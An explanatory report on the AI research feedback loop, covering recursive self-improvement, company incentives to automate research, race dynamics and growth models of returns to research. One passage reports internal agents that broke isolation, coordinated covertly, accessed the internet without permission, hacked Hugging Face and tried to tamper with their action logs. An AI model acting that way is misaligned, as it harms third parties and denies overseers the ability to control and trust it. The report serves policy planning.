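# Planning under uncertainty about recursive self-improvement and the automation of AI research

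## What is the AI research feedback loop, and where could it lead?

The AI research feedback loop is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which can then give more help with their own successors. It has already begun. At the leading AI companies, AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to *Technical primer*, an introduction that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. Progress could keep accelerating, settle at a faster pace, or speed up only temporarily, and governments, companies and funders have to plan while nobody knows how far it will go.

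### Good's argument and the step it assumes

Most later discussion starts from an argument by Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagines a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

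The date was wrong, but the word "unquestionably" is the more interesting problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the argument depends on repetition: one AI system builds a second, which builds a third. For that chain to speed up, designing a better machine has to stay feasible as the machines improve. Suppose each new machine does research twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement of the same size takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the improvements come faster and faster. If it takes three times as much, they come more and more slowly, even though every machine is cleverer than its designer.

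Good did not predict which it would be. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Experience in other fields gives some reason for doubt. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, farming and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate, because people find the easy things first.

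### Once round the loop

A company with a capable model can run many copies of it to do AI research. The copies propose changes to the training process, write the code, and test whether the changes help. Some of the changes raise *algorithmic efficiency*, a measure of how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. With better algorithms and the same chips, the company can train a more capable model and use that one to do further research.

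To keep going, the loop needs human researchers for as long as AI does parts of the work badly. It also needs three kinds of computing power. *Training compute* is used for the run that produces the finished model, and *experimental compute* is used to try out ideas beforehand. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. *Inference compute* runs the models once they exist, including the copies that do research. The models also need data to learn from, such as text, demonstrations by experts, or problems whose answers a computer can check.

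Any of these can become a *bottleneck*, an input that limits the total however much the others improve. A million automated researchers would add little if they all had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists measure the strength of each link in the loop by its *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop.

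This kind of feedback isn't new, since engineers have long used each generation of chips to run the software that helps them design the next. AI may differ in how much of the work it can take over. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how much research labour AI could supply. OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. That works out to the daily labour of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. It also measures labour rather than discoveries, and 20 million researchers would duplicate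 much of each other's work.

A wider feedback loop runs through money. More capable models earn more revenue or attract more investment, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms.

### Five ideas that people run together

Much of the disagreement about the loop is partly a disagreement about words, and it helps to pull five ideas apart.

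Cunningham and colleagues define *R&D automatability* as AI's ability to make, on its own, technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. *AI research automation* is the actual use of AI systems to do research work that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that AI is able to do. A company can also hand over a large part of the work well before AI can do all of it. Anthropic, for example, said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

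*Recursive self-improvement* is the hardest of the five terms to define. AISI notes that people often reserve it for full automation, with no human intervention needed. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to humans doing none, including cases where the gains soon stop. AI companies also disagree on the meaning, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people already used one generation of models to write code for the next. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" refers to. Ord counts both a system that edits its own files and a system that builds an entirely new one. The broad meaning is more useful for planning: AI systems contribute to better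 AI systems, which then contribute more. It leaves open how much people still do and whether progress speeds up.

*Self-sustaining acceleration*, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, means that AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Progress that speeds up only because companies keep buying more chips doesn't count. Full automation doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since ideas may get harder to find faster than the number of automated researchers grows. Nor is full automation required, because the definition allows for human researchers as long as their number stays constant.

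Two of the most useful papers on the subject use the term *intelligence explosion* to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord retells a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows how this could happen in theory. In the model, AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, so each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, because some limit would stop the process first.

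Chan and colleagues use "explosion" in a more practical sense, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This is the version that matters to planners, because their laws and grants take years. Chan and colleagues say that a software-only explosion requires a self-sustaining acceleration. But a self-sustaining acceleration isn't necessarily an explosion, because it could stay mild for a long time.

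### Why software can feed back faster than chips

The time one cycle of the loop takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*, depends on what the AI is improving. Developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.

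Getting new chips into use is slow because somebody has to build the machinery, the factory and then the data centre. Better software can run on chips a company already has, so the company can put an improved model to work on the next round of research almost at once.

The quickest loops are probably not the ones to worry about, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to stop improving soon if the model inside stays the same. Larger gains usually require training a new model, which can take three months or more. Realistically, then, the software loop takes months, which is still much faster than the years needed for hardware.

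An intelligence explosion through software alone would also be harder for outsiders to see. The research organisation Forethought, in the podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), describes it as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. A factory takes years to build in plain view, whereas a better algorithm can go from idea to use inside one company. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

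### Three paths

If outside inputs stopped growing, AI progress could slow, hold its rate or keep speeding up, depending on whether 1% better algorithms raise the rate of further improvement by less than 1%, exactly 1% or more than 1%. Outside inputs are growing for now, which makes the three paths harder to tell apart, but they are still the right ones to plan around.

On one path, the speed-up fades. AI might help a great deal with some parts of the research and hardly at all with the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chips. If kernels run at 50% of their possible efficiency, further work can at most double it. Once such gains run out, progress depends on whatever AI can't yet improve. On this path, a government has time to watch and amend its rules. A company that borrowed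 heavily to buy chips because it expected acceleration may struggle to pay for them. Foundations and public agencies that fund research on AI's safety and effects have time for slow investments, such as training new researchers, to produce results.

A steady but faster pace looks improbable in the simple mathematics because it needs an exact balance. It could arise more naturally if each cycle of the loop improved the system by the same proportion and cycles couldn't get shorter than some minimum. Growth would then settle at a new, higher rate, which Ord finds quite plausible. This may already be happening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the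 pace stayed at double, a law meant to last ten years would face ten years' worth of change in five. Companies would have half the time to test each advance in capability. Funders would need to decide on grants in weeks instead of months, and to expect some questions to become outdated before anyone answers them.

The stakes are highest if the acceleration is sustained. It could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, but it could also bring forward dangers, possibly faster than the defenses against them. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one by one. Governments would also face the chance that a rival state or a single company turns a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People inside AI companies would do less and less of the research,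 so they would have fewer chances to notice that something had gone wrong. Research funded by a three-year grant might produce results only after the decisions it was supposed to inform.

Even then, the acceleration could be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term it is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than across the economy.

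The possible paths look alike at the start. A growth spurt and a sustained acceleration both begin with progress speeding up, and even a sustained acceleration must eventually level off. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. Experts at the July 2025 workshop on which CSET based its report did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. They had different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle the matter, and an extreme scenario may be hard to detect in advance or rule out.

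Preparation takes years. In one calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about eighteen months of full automation, assuming that the returns to research stay at their historical level and no other bottleneck appears. A legislature that waited for full automation and then spent two years on a bill would be too late. Companies need safeguards in place before they hand research over to AI, and funders can't produce experienced safety researchers on demand. Waiting for certainty is therefore a bet on the *slow scenario*, in which progress stays near its earlier pace or fades.

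Planning only for the *fast scenario*, in which automated research sharply accelerates AI progress, has its own risks. Restrictions could delay benefits, and a government could misuse its new powers, for instance by slowing down every company except one it favours. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND has advised the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open because so much about the path of AI progress is unknown. One way to keep options open is to prepare a measure in advance and agree on a *trigger*, an observation that will put it into effect.

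## Do economic incentives push companies to automate AI research?

The time available to prepare depends partly on how hard AI companies try to automate their own research. They have strong commercial reasons to do so, and their spending suggests that they are trying. They also have reasons to hold back, mainly that automated research competes with paying customers for chips and that agents sometimes do serious damage.

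### Why companies start with their own research

AI research suits automation better than most skilled work does. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital and many parts have a clear measure of success, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. An agent can do these parts without a laboratory, and a computer can check many of the results. AI companies also know this work better than any other. They already have their own researchers' code and records of their experiments and results, whereas to automate tax law they would first have to collect examples of how tax lawyers work.

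Good researchers are scarce and expensive. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure some of them from rivals, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at Forethought, told Transformer that the biggest innovations may come from only "double digits" of top researchers. No company can hire a thousand people like that at any salary, but if an AI system could do their work, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

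Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Most of the rest goes on computing power, so an agent that helps researchers waste less of it could be worth more than one that replaces some of the researchers.

A lead over rivals also brings in money. OpenAI says that research improvements "strengthen our products and lower the cost of serving them", and it has more than a billion active users, so even a small saving on each request adds up to a large sum. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that the loop from revenue to more chips already operates within individual companies. Companies can raise capital even before they earn the revenue, because their valuations depend on whether investors believe they have a technical edge.

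Some motives for automating AI research are not commercial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives safety as one reason for the work. An automated researcher could also study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and help build defences against dangerous AI. The people in a company who worry most about the technology may therefore want to automate research too.

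### What the companies are spending

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it said it already had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Announcing a goal is easy, so the company's use of its own chips is better evidence of what it wants.

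According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how large it has become.

In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fits the trend reported in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for the research group Epoch AI. The trend can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring usage to nearly $10 million per researcher per day.

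Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the latest figure is 5.7. Agent use has also grown faster in research than in the company's other departments. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 56-fold in research and 13-fold in legal, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

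The same is happening at Anthropic, where AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research work entirely to AI. But high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, still made up a minimal fraction of what agents at OpenAI wrote in August.

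### An illustrative break-even

The example below illustrates how much more a researcher would have to produce to justify $2,400 a day. Only the $2,400 comes from OpenAI, and the other amounts are assumptions.

Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and directs experiments that use $2 million of computing power a year, so pay is a third of the total, in line with the estimate above. Over 250 working days, the total comes to $12,000 a day. Agents add $2,400 a day, raising the total by 20% to $14,400. If the researcher then gets over 20% more useful results from the same experimental compute, each result costs the company less than before.

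That could happen if agents catch bugs before a run starts or help pick better experiments. But agents may only let the researcher run more experiments, each needing as much computing power as before. In that case the compute bill grows in proportion to the results, and the only saving is on the researcher's time. Output then has to rise by 60% ($2,400 divided by $4,000).

Let *W* be the researcher's daily pay, *E* the daily cost of experimental compute and *A* the daily cost of the agents. The break-even rise in output is *A*/(*W* + *E*) if the agents help get more results from the same experimental compute, and *A*/*W* if each extra result needs as much compute as before.

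| Daily cost of agents | Rise needed with the same experimental compute | Rise needed if compute grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 (half of list price) | 10% | 30% |
| $2,400 (the median in October, at list price) | 20% | 60% |
| $7,000 (a heavy user in August, at list price) | 58% | 175% |

The top row is there because OpenAI doesn't pay its own list price. The price it charges outside developers has to cover the chips and electricity that answer a request, and also contribute to training the next model, salaries, serving free ChatGPT users and, eventually, profit. When an OpenAI researcher sends the same request, the company pays only for the chips and electricity. If those come to half of the list price, the thresholds halve too.

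This reasoning assumes OpenAI has spare chips. If it is turning customers away because it has none left, each hour of agent time it uses itself is an hour it could have sold, so the list price is roughly the right one to use.

The example also leaves out that a company can use one good idea everywhere, which is the main attraction of research. Someone who finds a way to serve a billion users 1% more cheaply is worth far more than $12,000 a day to the company, so a much smaller rise in that person's output would pay for the agents.

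A survey of 101 OpenAI staff offers weak evidence that the agents meet the stricter threshold. The median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could match the full team's output, each person would be producing 67% more, which is just above the threshold. But nobody had to make the trade, and the respondents don't pay for the agents. A smaller team with the same budget would also have more experimental compute per person, which would raise each person's output without any help from AI.

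### Reasons to hold back

A company that gives chips to its research agents has to take them from other uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a company's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, while research brings it in later, if at all. A company that needs revenue soon, perhaps because it has to show investors that it can finance its own growth, may prefer to serve customers. Outsiders can't see how companies are making this choice. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much inference compute goes to research and found none.

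A company that does put money into research might get further by buying more chips for experiments than by running agents. In the example above, spending $2,400 a day on chips would increase the researcher's experimental compute by 30%, so agents have to help more than that extra compute would. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a startup that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that automating research effort is useful but won't drive enormous progress by itself. The five researchers at leading AI companies whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) also expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck. But a researcher can start another agent the same day, while new chips can take a long time to arrive.

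Rivals can also copy advances, which reduces the reward for making them. Some rivals release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A company that gets a better model by spending heavily on automated research can charge a premium for it only until something similar is available elsewhere.

Companies try to slow the copying by keeping their methods secret. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful in assessing Anthropic's progress, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Davidson expects companies to have more reason to keep their newest models private if automated research becomes the main source of progress. Doing so would protect their lead, but they would give up the revenue from selling those models.

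Finally, agents can do expensive damage. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Damage to another company can also lead to lawsuits and new regulation.

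Safety restrictions may set a company's research back less than they appear to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. This makes it easier for the company to be cautious, but it also means that restricting one model may do little to slow the company's research as a whole.

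### How a race changes the choice

Competition can make every company automate faster than it would without rivals. In an example with invented numbers, two companies share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. If both automate at the same pace, each gets $10 billion. If only one automates fast, it gets $15 billion and its rival gets $5 billion. Automating fast also costs a company an expected $2 billion a year in accidents.

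If its rival is cautious, a company makes $13 billion by going fast and $10 billion by being cautious. If its rival goes fast, the company makes $8 billion by going fast and $5 billion by being cautious. Going fast makes more money in both cases, so both companies do it and make $8 billion each, though they would make $10 billion each if both were cautious.

OpenAI sent mixed messages in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company described the speed-up in its research over the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the growing dangers. Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. The messages may have been mixed because OpenAI would like the whole industry to slow down but sees little point in doing so alone.

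The race model's conclusion depends on its numbers. Going fast pays because the $5 billion that changes hands is more than the $2 billion cost of accidents. If rivals could copy an advance so quickly that only $1 billion changed hands, or if accidents cost $6 billion, each company would do better to be cautious, whatever the other did. And if chips limited the pace of progress, so that automated research gave nobody much of a lead, companies would have little reason to race.

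Fast copying can also make the leading company more afraid to pause. If it stops for long enough, models that anyone can download may catch up with its own. This danger is smaller if its followers mostly copy, because without new work from the leader they would have to find the next advance themselves.

The model also assumes that each company chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Real companies choose again every few months, and one could offer to slow down for as long as the other did. Alternatively, a law could require both to slow down. Either arrangement needs some way to check that the companies comply, which is difficult when they automate research internally and treat the details as trade secrets.

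Even a company with no rivals could automate too fast. The $2 billion in the example includes only the company's own losses from accidents. When its agents break into someone else's systems, the victim bears part of the damage, and the company has little financial reason to count that part unless a court can make it pay.

### Are the companies exaggerating?

Companies have a financial reason to overstate how much AI is doing. Salvaggio sets Anthropic's claims about self-improvement beside its plan to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR's assessment, which Anthropic had commissioned, came out two weeks before the shares were due to begin trading. The Next Web similarly complains that every statistic in OpenAI's report on how its staff use Codex, its coding agent, comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

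The usual reply is that costly behaviour is harder to fake than a press release. Chips that run research agents can't serve customers at the same time. At list price, $2,400 a day per researcher comes to about $600 million a year for every thousand researchers, and a company that thought its agents were useless would have better uses for the money.

This reply is only partly convincing. The true cost may be well below list price, and outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of how much its agents are used. $600 million is also small compared with the sums investors are putting in. It is less than 0.05% of $1.4 trillion, so a company hoping for such a valuation could afford to spend that much on advertising.

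A company can also sincerely believe its spending is worthwhile and be wrong. Researchers don't pay for the agents they start, and some of the agents' work may be worthless. In October, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. The number of agent workdays includes runs that produce nothing.

But some of what OpenAI has published is poor advertising. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and they credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This is all hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole effort is a show for investors, although the favourable numbers could still be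 wrong.

The timing also suggests that researchers use agents because they find them useful. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, Greg Brockman said that around December 2025 models went from handling roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks to roughly 80%. The steep rise in agent use inside OpenAI came in the following months. Brockman is not a neutral source, and the same article mentions a significant body of work that questions companies' internal productivity figures. Still, the simplest explanation for the rise is that the tools got better and people began to use them.

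The leading companies are therefore very likely to keep trying to automate their research, and a planner can expect this even while doubting much of what they publish about it. But a large reward doesn't mean they will succeed. Drug companies have always had a great deal to gain from more productive research, yet their research has become less productive. AI companies could likewise spend billions on automated researchers and get only a temporary speed-up.

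## If AI did the research, would progress speed up or fade?

Drug research became less productive partly because of *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. AI research almost certainly has diminishing returns too, but a better AI system can help build its successor, which a new drug can't do. Progress speeds up or fades depending on whether the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

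### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace, about 35% growth a year, for almost half a century, but the number of researchers needed to do so rose to more than 18 times what it had been in the early 1970s.

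In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year in chips and about 5% in crop seeds. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that progress would fade if AI did the research. Chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort (35% a year against 6.8%). Suppose, unrealistically, that transistors could do chip research, so that doubling the number on a chip doubled the research workforce. Over forty years, Moore's law multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about a millionfold, while the research effort needed to sustain it grew roughly 18-fold. The workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress would have sped up enormously.

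The factor of five overstates what researchers contributed because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's measure of effort is money spent, which covers equipment as well as people. More researchers with the same equipment would have achieved less. Still, a self-improving technology could accelerate even if ideas in its field became much harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. According to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. For AI, let *A* be the quality of the software and *E* the research effort at work on it at a given moment. The equation is:

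dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more researchers working at once speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

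Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows whenever β is above 0. To keep progress steady, research effort has to grow too, with software growing λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. The factor of five for chips is an estimate of this kind.

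Now suppose AI does all the research. If better software halves the computing power needed to run each automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Fully automated research accelerates if *r*, which equals λ/β, is above 1, because the growth rate then rises as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls and research fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

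Better software can most safely be treated as adding researchers when it makes models cheaper to run. An improvement in training gives a company more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent but call this assumption potentially questionable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

### Two paths from the same start

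Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The size of the change depends on λ − β, because each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and so divides the time the next doubling takes by the same factor.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. In a fading case with the same start but λ = 0.7 and β = 1, *r* is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

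| Doubling | Accelerating case: length in months | Months since start | Fading case: length in months | Months since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107.0 |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. In the accelerating case this takes about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the fading case it takes almost nine years, and the ninth doubling alone takes about 24 months.

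For most of the first year, though, the two cases would be hard to tell apart. The second doubling ends after eight months in one and ten in the other, and measurements of software progress are far too imprecise to detect that difference. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from threefold to tenfold a year. The estimates vary partly because they cover different parts of the work. A government that watched only the pace of progress might not know which path it was on until much of the acceleration had happened.

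The starting pace also matters. The 4.5-month figure comes from human-led research. If millions of automated researchers began work at once, the first doubling could be much quicker. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that it takes one month. Everything in the table would then happen 4.5 times as fast, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive in less than four months.

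A quick start would make even the fading case hard to manage. Eth and Davidson calculate that with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still become about 30 times as good in a little under a year. They think this is very roughly the current yearly rate of progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined. So a country that stopped all growth in computing power when AI took over the research might still face about a year of progress at the current rate. (In their calculation each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, not 23%, because they leave out duplicated work.)

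### What history says about *r*

The exponents in the accelerating case come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an article Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI. They estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the average rate at which software in each field became more efficient with the growth in published papers, their proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues describe this proxy as the number of authors rather than papers. The earlier computer vision estimate that Eth and Davidson use did count authors.

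The central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three point towards acceleration, but the ranges around them are wide. Language models had the highest central estimate, and their 90% interval (the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the method is sound) runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, reach well below 1.

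Even these ranges leave out some of the uncertainty, because they don't account for errors in how research effort is measured. Language models build substantially on work in other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of them, uses a technique heavily inspired by computer vision research. Counting only language papers misses that work, while counting all AI papers includes many that had nothing to do with language.

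Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by the computing power and staff OpenAI had put into its research since late 2022. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs, yields an *r* of about 0.96. So for language models, one reasonable measure of effort gives an *r* of almost 2 and another gives an *r* just below the threshold. The lower figure is probably too low, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have grown more slowly. Including academia would reduce the growth in effort and so raise *r*.

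The effect of computing power is harder to separate out. Software improved while companies were also using far more chips, and some of the improvements only worked because of those chips. The transformer, for example, gives large gains in models trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones in models trained with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small ones. In the extreme case, capabilities would stall once better algorithms had made full use of the available training compute. An *r* estimated while computing power was growing rapidly would therefore be too high for a loop that had to run on a fixed stock of chips.

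Leaving out *post-training*, the work done on a model after pretraining, has the opposite effect. This work includes the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress. Most estimates of *r* cover only pretraining efficiency, so they omit both this work and better scaffolds. Counting these improvements would raise *r*, since the same researchers would have produced more progress than the estimates include.

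The 17-month figure also depends on a λ of 1.40, which, taken literally, means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers would have to make each other more productive for that to happen, and Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is still roughly right even though the data can't pin down the exponents separately. That may be good enough for predicting whether progress would accelerate, but not for predicting when. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17, so a planner shouldn't set a deadline by the shorter figure.

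### The case for acceleration, and its limits

Eth and Davidson collect estimates of *r* for more kinds of software, ranging from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Linear programming (a standard method for finding the best use of limited resources) has an *r* of 1.1, and image recognition, which they think is the closest to modern AI, has 1.4. Post-training and other improvements that multiply the gains from better training might double that figure. New abilities, which measures of efficiency don't fully capture, might double it again. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4.

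Eth and Davidson then reduce the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer experiments than past researchers with a growing one. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and together they are large enough to change whether the estimate implies that progress fades or accelerates. The final range runs from half the threshold of 1 to double it. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, if hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows things down.

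*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) similarly estimates that *r* for software is around 1, and gives about a 50% chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration. But it adds little independent evidence, because Tom Davidson co-wrote both studies and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and all three rely on estimates by the same few people at Epoch AI.

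Whatever *r* is now, it can't stay above 1 forever. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best. Once software was close to that best program, no amount of research would improve it much, and *r* would fall towards 0.

Something similar has happened in human history. Davidson and colleagues point out that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and also invented better ways to grow it. Population growth has since slowed because people chose to have smaller families, not because humanity ran out of food. A feedback loop can therefore end for reasons that have little to do with what drove it.

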